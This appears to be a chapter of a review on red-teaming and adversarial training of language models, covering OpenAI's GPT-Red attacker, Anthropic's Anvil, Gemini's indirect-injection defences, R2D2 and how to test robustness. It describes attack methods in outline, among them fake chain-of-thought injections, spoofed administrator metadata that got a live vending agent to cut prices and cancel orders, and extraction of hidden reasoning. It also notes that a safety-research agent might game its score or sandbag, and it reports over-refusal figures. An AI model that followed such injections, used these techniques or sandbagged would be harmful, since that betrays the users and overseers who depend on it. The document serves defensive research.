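GPT-Red works in a terminal. It writes an attack in a file and uses a tool to send the file to the defender. The tool returns the defender's response, often with its token probabilities and feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file or write a script that tests many variations at once. In one run, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

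To measure the value of this tool, OpenAI gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries, to use either for independent attempts or for sequential ones in which it could learn from each result. The sequential attempts broke more of the defender's rules, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI describes as "helpful-only". Using such a model avoids the refusals that hampered Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker.

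Each iteration of the full training cycle has seven steps:

1. Choose a task and a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and give the attacker the information that a real attacker might have.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final version. Discard the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. Check that the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
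5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Calculate a reward for each side.
7. Update both models with reinforcement learning.

In step 6, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. In the agent environments, the attacker earns its reward if the injection succeeds, while the defender has to resist the injection and also finish the user's task.

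GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, at the time OpenAI's best model. Its opponents included GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions and using coding tools. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, and OpenAI says that nobody has documented a larger safety training run.

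### Frozen attackers, trained attackers and many defenders

OpenAI tested whether training the attacker helps in a smaller experiment on direct injections. The defender, a small model from the GPT-5 series, trained against a frozen attacker working from instructions, a frozen attacker that could also query the defender, or an attacker that learned during the run. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments with AdvGame, most of the benefit remained when the attacker never got better at jailbreaking. The two results are compatible, since a learning attacker helped in both cases and OpenAI's attacker had far more ways to improve.

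During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Simple attempts to override the defender's instructions appeared early. More elaborate attacks appeared later, including what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's own reasoning so that it treats an injected instruction as something it had already decided to do.

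OpenAI also tested attacker and defender checkpoints from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers were better against nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones. This is better than the pattern with MAGIC's attacker, which became worse at attacking outside models late in training. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well mainly against the one defender it had practised on, and was more likely to have mode collapse.

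Even in self-play, an attacker with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that no single attack would beat them all. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the other eight. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. The query tool may explain part of this result, because the attacker uses it to refine each attack on the model it is meant to break.

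### How strong the attacker became

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers wrote indirect prompt injections. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human attackers broke it in 13%. Training explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it could submit only a single attack. It did much better when it could query the defender first, though not as well as GPT-Red. OpenAI adds that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

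GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

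In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. The training therefore seems to help mainly on hard targets.

### What GPT-5.6 learned from

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models. Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. After it finished training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, along with many ordinary tasks.

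GPT-5.6 appears to have learned from the attacks of a finished attacker rather than training jointly with one. This is closer to a single round than to the self-play in OpenAI's smaller experiment. That experiment showed that a defender benefits when its attacker keeps learning, but the result may not carry over to GPT-5.6. Over a longer period, though, OpenAI has been working in rounds. It used weaker precursors of GPT-Red to train earlier models, trained GPT-Red against those models, and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

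OpenAI says in its paper that it has used these attackers for every production model since GPT-5.2, but in its announcement it says since GPT-5.3. Either way, the later models that OpenAI compares with GPT-5.6 had already been trained against automated attackers of some kind.

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. Because the attacker is a separate model, the company can give users a more robust defender without giving them a model trained to attack.

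### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

To test whether GPT-5.6 could handle harder attacks than those it was trained on, OpenAI sorted sets of GPT-Red's indirect injections by how often they succeeded over repeated trials. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one dataset in each domain, such as web search, and the whole agentic coding domain, in which a model works on software with wide access to tools.

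On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6's robustness, meaning its average rate of success as a defender, ranged from just above 50% to 89%. Many of the test attacks were chosen for their strength, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures. Still, training on GPT-Red's weaker attacks gave only partial protection against its stronger ones. The coding result is probably the most informative about new products, since GPT-5.6 had not been trained on injections in that kind of work.

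OpenAI also reports several much better results, but they measure different things.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | Resisted from just above 50% to 89% |
| Scenarios from the 2025 competition | New attacks by GPT-Red, which could query the defender | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the same competition | People | None succeeded |
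| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Sol failed on 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% |

#### The replayed competition

The figure of under 4% comes from a test in which GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model since GPT-5.3 in the competition scenarios. Success fell with every new model. This rate is per attempt, so it isn't comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much easier than others, but an attacker who keeps trying could still break more than 4% of the scenarios. The protections that OpenAI puts around the model in its products would lower the rate, but the test left them out.

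The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, which had also written GPT-5.6's training attacks. A different attacker might have found more weaknesses.

#### Attacks written by people

OpenAI also replayed the injections that people had written for the competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted them all. The grader counted one as a success, but a person who checked it found that the grader was wrong. The replay is the only test of indirect injections with attacks that did not come from GPT-Red. However, people wrote these attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and nobody adapted them to it, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would resist new attacks from the same people.

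#### Direct injections

The 0.05% figure, from OpenAI's announcement, means that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections. It doesn't cover malicious emails, web pages or files. The rate also depends on which direct injections are used. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, about 80 times the headline rate, though GPT-5.1 failed on 94.8% of them.

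OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model is a better opponent for training the next attacker. But with a success rate as low as 0.05%, the next attacker would earn too little reward to learn much, so OpenAI would probably need a stronger starting model, easier opponents mixed in with GPT-5.6, or new kinds of environment.

#### What these results leave unclear

OpenAI ran and graded the tests behind all of these figures, though some of the attacks come from outside the company, including a set from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack and defend passwords. OpenAI says that errors in labels and rewards prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of the tests.

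OpenAI credits GPT-Red with much of the improvement. For direct injections, it compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had robustness training but wasn't trained on attacks from strong automated attackers. The two models differ in many other ways, and neither the paper nor the announcement compares GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The very large gain on fake chain-of-thought attacks is hard to explain by general progress alone. The steady improvement in the competition scenarios is weaker evidence of GPT-Red's effect, because better reasoning could also make a model harder to trick.

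OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not decline and that tests for over-refusal showed no problem, but its announcement gives no figures for either. It also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's prompt injection results are therefore a poor guide to how well it resists a persistent user who wants harmful help.

### Retraining a filter instead of the model

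Developers can also leave the model as it is and improve a filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or replies. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so retraining it takes less compute, and changing it can't damage the model's other skills. However, it can still block harmless requests.

Filters can miss an attack when they check the prompt and the reply separately. Anthropic originally used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies, and some jailbreaks got past both. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless without the prompt showing that the user meant the phrase as code for chemical ingredients. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt, and successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half.

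*DuoGuard* (2025), by Deng, Yang and colleagues, applies two-player reinforcement learning to filters that work in several languages. OpenAI lists it among the three earlier projects most similar to GPT-Red, along with Self-RedTeam and Ma and colleagues' Red Teaming Game. DuoGuard differs in that its defender is only a classifier, which has a simpler job than a chatbot because it labels text and doesn't have to write a useful reply.

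#### Anvil

Anvil, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, searches for weaknesses in the classifiers that protect Claude models. It runs several copies of Claude in parallel, each of which tests a protected model, reads the replies and changes its approach. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns. Anthropic built Anvil because human testers were taking too long, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. In one campaign, testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on eight biology questions and found a severe jailbreak for only one.

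Anvil attacked the same eight questions with each of three generations of classifier in place. It found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched them in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information.

Anvil missed some types of attack that people found, though. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 types of strategy. People and Anvil shared 30 types, while 18 appeared only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. The 18 human-only types were weaker on average, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's 6. But developers who improved a filter using only Anvil's attacks would have no examples of a third of the 54 types.

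In cybersecurity, Anvil had to get a protected model to complete whole attacks in a simulated environment. It succeeded on all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported success on 11. Anthropic accepted only 2, because in the other 9 the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. That rule is reasonable for measuring one model's safeguards, but the 9 rejected cases also matter for estimating the danger, because a criminal wouldn't follow it.

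The safeguards raised the number of messages needed for most tasks from 100–1,000 to 1,000–10,000. In the worst case, the attacker needed 28 times as many messages as without the safeguards.

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare successive versions of a filter that stops Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. The researchers collected 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using these sessions cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. The speed matters for a product because a slow test may not fit between finishing a new version and releasing it.

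The filter improved a great deal against old attacks, but it only slowed Anvil itself. In a replay of fixed attacks, the share that the filter missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt, the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak roughly tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The success rate of real users' attempts to extract the hidden reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes to its protections at the same time and acknowledges that it can't credit the whole improvement to Anvil.

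智东西 reports that Anvil works better when it runs on a stronger Claude model. It also depends on Anthropic switching off the attacker's own safeguards. When left on, those safeguards blocked 97% of sessions, and 85% at the first request. An outsider would therefore struggle to copy Anvil with the public version of Claude, but might succeed with a capable model that lacks such safeguards.

These are Anthropic's own results, though there is some outside evidence about earlier versions of its filters. The US and British governments' AI testing bodies attacked those versions around the time of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, which its engineers used to strengthen the system.

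### Agents that run both halves of the loop

In the work on GPT-Red and Anvil, researchers still decide how to respond to what the attacker finds. Some newer projects give more of that work to an AI agent. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's automated alignment agent, A3, as responding to a safety concern by following a fixed sequence of steps to generate examples and fine-tune a model on them.

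In their own experiment, in November 2026, they gave the agent more freedom. They took a version of Gemma 4 12B, an open model, that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests, and asked GPT-6.1 Sol to make it safe while keeping it useful. The agent had one GPU server, access to OpenAI's models and 12 hours. It wrote its own training conversations, fine-tuned Gemma on them, checked the result and tried again with a different set. Each attempt started from the same unsafe model, so the agent could improve the result only by designing better training data, not by training for longer.

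The agent could test its attempts any number of times on 338 questions. Skye and Eam kept another 337 for the end. Both sets came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judged every answer three times. The score rewarded Gemma for avoiding harmful help, answering harmless questions, giving valid reasons when it refused, and offering whatever help it safely could. Among other limits that applied regardless of score, the researchers would reject any version that refused harmless requests over five percentage points more often than the starting model.

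The agent's chosen version used 1,098 different conversations. These are its results on the final questions:

| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Harmful help, share of verdicts | Refusals of harmless requests, share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Refusals removed | 70.9% | 0% |
| After the agent's training | 0.2% | 7.2% |

The trained model gave harmful help less often than Google's official version, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often. Its refusal rate rose by 7.2 points, which exceeded the five-point limit the agent had to meet on the first set of questions. The agent had tried dozens of versions on those questions and kept the best, so some overfitting is likely. The final set was also small, with 116 harmless questions, so the 7.2-point increase corresponds to about eight of them.

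This loop also had no attacker. The questions stayed the same and seem to have contained no disguised requests, so the results don't show whether the repaired model would resist a jailbreak. An agent could in principle run a search such as Rainbow Teaming on each version of the model and write new training data in response to the attacks that worked.

Skye and Eam point out that an agent in this position might learn to exploit the score or deliberately do poor safety research. They suggest checking its work by testing it on unfamiliar kinds of scenarios, having both people and AI review it, and repeating the tests on different models.

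## Testing the defender on attacks it was not trained on

After training, a defender will face attackers that its developers didn't build, so developers estimate how well it will resist them by attacking it themselves. The result depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks, and on whether anyone adapted the test attacks to the finished defender. The table lists the usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

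| Test attacks | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from the training attacker | The defender learned more than the exact prompts it saw | Every other style of attack |
| The training attacker's strongest attacks, held back | Resistance extends to harder attacks of a familiar kind | Other kinds of attack, and new attacks that suit the retrained defender |
| Attacks in new tasks and domains | The defence doesn't depend on one topic or tool | New ways of attacking |
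| Attacks from other automated attackers | The defence isn't tied to one attacker's habits | Strategies that none of these attackers tries |
| Attacks from people | The defence withstands some human inventiveness | What people with more time, skill or knowledge of the defence would find |
| Attacks developed against the finished defender | This attacker failed with this budget | Stronger attackers and larger budgets |

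A successful attack proves that the defender has a weakness, but a hundred failed attacks may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong place. The order of tests by strictness is rough because a test can be strict in one respect and lax in another. For example, if testers put an injection written for last year's model in an unfamiliar tool, the task is new to the defender, but nobody has adapted the attack.

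### Attacks close to the training data

Defenders usually do very well on new samples from the attacker they were trained against, but much less well when that attacker can search again. Samvelyan and colleagues' defender resisted nearly all the held-out prompts, but when the researchers reran their search against it, 39% of the resulting prompts worked.

If developers split the attacks into training and test sets at random, the test may be too easy. Suppose an attacker writes 20 versions of the novel about the con artist. The split might put 16 in the training set and four in the test set, and a defender trained on the 16 will probably resist the four. Developers get a stricter test if they keep every version of one strategy, or every attack on one tool, out of training.

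Holding back the strongest attacks makes the test even stricter, and GPT-5.6 resisted only just over half of the attacks on its hardest held-out test. But developers can rank attacks only by how well they worked on an earlier model, and retraining can change the ranking. For example, after Wang and colleagues' defender learned to resist role play, technical wording became one of the attacker's best strategies.

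### How a defender overfits to one attacker

If most successful attacks in training use a fictional story, the defender can learn to recognise the harmful request inside the story, or it can learn to treat any story as a sign of an attack. Both rules fit the training data equally well. A defender that has learned the second rule will refuse harmless requests that involve stories, and may still comply when the same harmful request is framed as a technical manual.

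The range of attacks the attacker writes also limits the defender's training. An attacker that writes only attacks framed as fiction gives the defender no training on requests split over several innocent questions, even if the defender learns the right lesson from every example.

Using the same judge to select training data and score the final test can hide the defender's failures, because the harmful replies the judge misses never enter the training data and then count as safe in the test.

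These problems leave different patterns in the results:

- With a narrow range of attacks, the ASR falls steeply for the training attacker and hardly at all for others that used to be about as effective.
- A defender that relies on surface features also refuses harmless prompts with the same features.
- An error in the judge appears when a different judge scores the same replies, as when MAGIC's ASR on disguised requests more than doubled.

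Testers need the original model's results for comparison, because some attacks fail against almost any model. If the attack success rate falls by similar amounts across unrelated attackers, the defender has probably learned something general.

### R2D2 and a single optimisation attack

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues gave an early example of overfitting to one attacker with a training method called R2D2. Its attacker was GCG, which searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by complying. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. This was too slow for training, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually. At each of 500 training steps, they picked eight attacks, ran five steps of GCG on each against the current defender, and trained the defender on the results. Every 50 steps, they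 restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

For an attack $x$, the loss was

$$L=-\log\big(1-f(t\mid x)\big)-\log f(r\mid x)+L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f$ is the probability the defender gives to a reply, $t$ is the compliant opening that GCG targets, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The last term is the ordinary supervised training loss on helpful conversations. The first term is 0.69 when the opening has a probability of 50% and 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%. This term depends only on that one opening, so the defender can reduce it without learning to avoid other ways of complying.

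The researchers compared the defender with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but not trained on the attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench's test requests. TAP revises readable prompts as PAIR does, but explores several lines of revision at once and drops the weaker ones.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% |
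| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| Plain harmful requests, no disguise | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

The pattern is clearest on HarmBench's simplest requests, which involve no copyrighted text or accompanying document. On these, GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to zero, while TAP's fell only from 84.3% to 78.6%. Training against GCG's gibberish-like strings gave little protection against TAP's attacks, which are written in ordinary English.

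R2D2 helped against some attacks very different from GCG, including the jailbreaks written by people. But Zephyr had answered two-thirds of the plain harmful requests, so it had little refusal training to begin with. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to refuse at all, which ordinary refusal training might have taught just as well.

Averages can hide this kind of overfitting. R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR among the models tested, partly because seven of the 16 text attacks optimise strings of tokens, as GCG does, and R2D2 resisted all seven well. Llama 2 7B Chat showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 31.9% for GCG and 9.1% for TAP. Llama would have been the better choice for a developer worried about attacks in ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different kinds of attack.

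### What transfers across attacks and model sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied transfer more systematically, mostly with classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam email. A program can check whether an attack has changed a classifier's answer, so the results don't depend on a judge that could make mistakes.

The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers ran GCG against the current model, added 200 new attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacks and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

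Protection also extended to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a string one token at a time without using the defender's weights, at every model size and roughly in proportion to the protection against GCG. Training on random strings protected models much less against GCG. The ASR on small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. This is a good reason to train on the strongest attack available, at least when the weaker ones take a similar form.

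The researchers also changed the position of the hostile string, which always came at the end of the text in training. When they inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model of any size resisted it reliably. The attack method was the same, so the defense the models learned apparently depended on where the string appeared. The researchers ran the test with the string at the start only once per model because of its cost, but the failure was large.

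Researchers have tested loops on chatbots with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The advantage of larger models suggests that a much larger production model might generalise better from the same attacks. But classifiers and chatbots do different jobs, and even the largest classifiers failed when the string moved to the start.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. For a model of fixed size, when developers doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% attack success rate with less than twice as much compute. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every size tested, and it grew when they switched to an attack that the defender hadn't trained on. The advantage shrank as models got larger, so defenders might eventually come out ahead if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

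The attack success rate also rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, so developers should report results for several compute budgets rather than just one.

### Gemini under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, has the clearest comparison of old attacks with new ones. The researchers tested whether text hidden in an email or a calendar event could make an agent leak private information from its conversation with the user, such as a passport number. A program counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the right function call with the private information in it.

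The researchers used three automated attacks:

- In their version of TAP, a language model writes and revises injections, and the search keeps those that bring the agent's output closest to the intended function call.
- In actor-critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, using the probability that the agent will make the call.
- Beam search starts with a plain instruction and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability.

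A fourth method used successful injections from the first three as examples to generate thousands more in varied styles. To get good training responses, the researchers added a warning about private data to the prompt and kept responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool.

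#### Fixed attacks

The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that were missing from Gemini 2.5's adversarial training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. This test alone would have suggested that Gemini 2.5 was well protected, even with new tools.

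#### Adaptive attacks

The researchers then reran the three searches against Gemini 2.5. The ASR here is the share of test conversations in which each search's best single injection worked. Because the attacker can't see the user's conversation in advance, one injection has to work for many users.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0, no injection defences | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
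| | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, not in training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, by which they seem to mean percentage points. But a real attacker would use the best of the three methods, which reduces the improvement for the calendar tool to about five points. Even with the email tool, one injection still worked in more than half of the conversations, compared with 18% in the fixed test on tools absent from training, so running the search again made more difference than changing the tool.

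As with R2D2, the defender learned to resist strings of random-looking tokens much better than attacks in ordinary language. Beam search failed completely on the calendar tool, which the defender had not seen in adversarial training. The training data also included TAP's injections, but this was not enough to protect the new tool from TAP.

The comparison also involves two generations of model, so it can't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset its robustness training, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following injected ones. They tested both models without the extra safeguards in Google's products. The results are also weak evidence about the Gemini models of 2026.

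The training and the final test also used the same three attack algorithms. Shi and colleagues say that protection against unknown attacks is therefore "unquantifiable", and they recommend adding other safeguards. For example, combining Gemini 2.5 with an instruction not to reveal private information lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that drop came from the instruction, which alone had lowered the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. The instruction might also stop an agent from sharing information that the user wants shared, and the researchers think it may be overfitted to these simple attacks, which need only one function call.

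### Attackers who know the defence

In the fullest form of adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the defence works and designs an attack around it, rather than just rerunning a search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They broke most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. On a subset of the scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

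The human result came from a competition with over 500 participants. It shows that a team relying on one automated attacker will miss weaknesses that a crowd can find, but not that one person would beat the search. In Anthropic's comparison for its filters, a third of the attack types in the samples likewise appeared only among the human attacks.

Replaying old human attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, is a weaker test than having people attack the finished model. Developers can give skilled people the model, a description of its defences and enough time, then report how long the attackers took to break it, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their story classifier.

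A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences around Gemini 2.0, including filters and added instructions, against the same three searches. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence did better than a search run against the defended model. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. Testers who ran only the new search would then overestimate the defence, so they should replay the old attacks too.

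The size of the search also matters, because failing to find an attack is much more meaningful after a large search. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to develop a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours (about 80 years on one GPU) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. It says human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps in the safeguards. But OpenAI's tests covered the whole set of safeguards, so they can't show how much the model itself learned from its training.

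### Tests by other groups

Developers choose the attacks, settings and judge for their own tests, so results from other groups are valuable even on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues, who developed Self-RedTeam, reported that its self-play training cut Qwen2.5-7B's ASR by about 43% relative to the untrained model, both on DAN and on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. Two 2026 papers then tested Self-RedTeam to compare it with their own methods. Paulus and colleagues found no change on DAN, while Wen and colleagues measured a 37% cut on the disguised requests.

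The protection against disguised requests therefore seems real, while the protection against DAN may depend on the test settings. The disagreement doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, because competing researchers have little incentive to get the best results from a rival's method, and the groups may have scored replies differently. Tests by researchers without a competing method would be more convincing.

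### Whether a varied, improving attacker protects more widely

Supporters of the loop can reply that many of these failures come from narrow or outdated training attacks. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke trained a model on attacks prepared in advance. The researchers say that, in image classification, only training that optimises attacks inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. An attacker that keeps changing and uses many strategies might therefore prepare a defender for a much wider range of attacks.

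Some results from joint training support this. Defenders trained against OpenAI's learning attacker did better on attacks they had not been trained on, as did defenders trained with DACE's reward for variety combined with replay. Adaptive attacks also rarely broke the agents that He and colleagues trained on PIPETTE's varied attacks.

Other results show that an improving attacker isn't enough by itself. R2D2's attacker optimised its strings against the current defender throughout training, but it always produced the same kind of attack, so the defender remained vulnerable to TAP. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including DataSentinel, a detector trained with a min–max objective to catch adaptive injections.

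Variety also helps less when the form of the attack changes. DACE's defender still failed on most goals against X-Teaming, which spreads a request over a conversation. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of varied injections, but TAP could still exploit a new tool. Those injections were developed against earlier models, so the Gemini result is weak evidence about a training loop whose attacker keeps learning.

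OpenAI's production results are consistent with the reply but don't test it very well. OpenAI says that on its hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That is clear progress on one benchmark, but it doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker that favors different methods.

In a direct test, developers would train two copies of the same model, one on a fixed set of varied attacks and the other against a varied attacker that keeps learning. Both would get the same number of examples, the same judge and the same harmless prompts. An outside team would then develop new attacks against each defender, using several budgets. If the second defender held up better, the improvement would come from the attacker's continued learning. Neither the Self-RedTeam experiments nor OpenAI's published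 tests of GPT-5.6 include this comparison.

Training on varied attacks probably protects a model against a wider range of attacks in a familiar form, such as a single message in ordinary language. The evidence that it protects against new forms, such as attacks spread over a conversation, is much weaker.

### What a low success rate means after many attempts

OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for direct injections sounds close to zero, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

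$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.0005$, this gives about 5% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000 and 92% after 5,000. An automated attacker can easily make thousands of attempts if nothing stops it.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the true chance can be lower or higher. It is lower if a few targets cause most of the failures. Suppose 1% of targets fail on 5% of attempts and the rest never fail. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one random target has only about a 1% chance of success, which is the chance of picking a target that can fail. For any given average rate, differences between targets always lower the chance for an attacker who can only attack one of them.

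But many attackers can choose their targets. If the attacker makes one attempt at each of 1,000 random targets, the chance of at least one success returns to about 39%. An attacker who knows which targets are weak has an even chance after about 14 attempts.

The chance also rises if the attacker learns from failures, as GPT-Red does when it revises its drafts. If the success rate starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 96%. An average over a fixed set of attacks can't reflect this learning.

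An attacker can email the same indirect injection to many people. If an injection has a 0.05% chance of working on a typical user, sending it to a million inboxes would produce 500 successes on average. This average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the worst case is worse if they are correlated. If all users run the same model, most injections may do nothing while an occasional one works on almost everyone. This is a realistic concern, because Shi and colleagues' best calendar injection worked in 94.6% of their test conversations.

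Developers can reduce the number of attempts an attacker makes by limiting how often an account can send requests, blocking suspicious accounts and patching weaknesses quickly. These measures help less against an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model or a similar one, since developers would see only the finished attack.

Small tests can't show that an attack's success rate is very low. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, testers would need about 6,000 attempts with no successes. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

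## Measuring and limiting the loss of helpfulness

Developers have to measure how much helpfulness a defender loses in training, as well as how well it blocks attacks. A defender can become less helpful in four ways. It may refuse harmless requests that look harmful, write worse answers in ordinary conversation, or lose general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. An agent may also abandon its task, or ignore instructions it should follow, when it encounters something that resembles an attack. A model can get worse in one of these ways while staying the same or improving in the others.

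### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, is the usual test of over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, such as a question about killing a Linux process. Another 200 prompts are similar but harmful, so a model can't do well on the whole set by answering everything. OR-Bench applies the same idea to about 80,000 prompts written by language models, with 600 toxic ones as a control. Researchers sometimes use only the control. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, for example, reports OR-Bench scores only for the toxic prompts, so its OR-Bench scores don't measure over-refusal.

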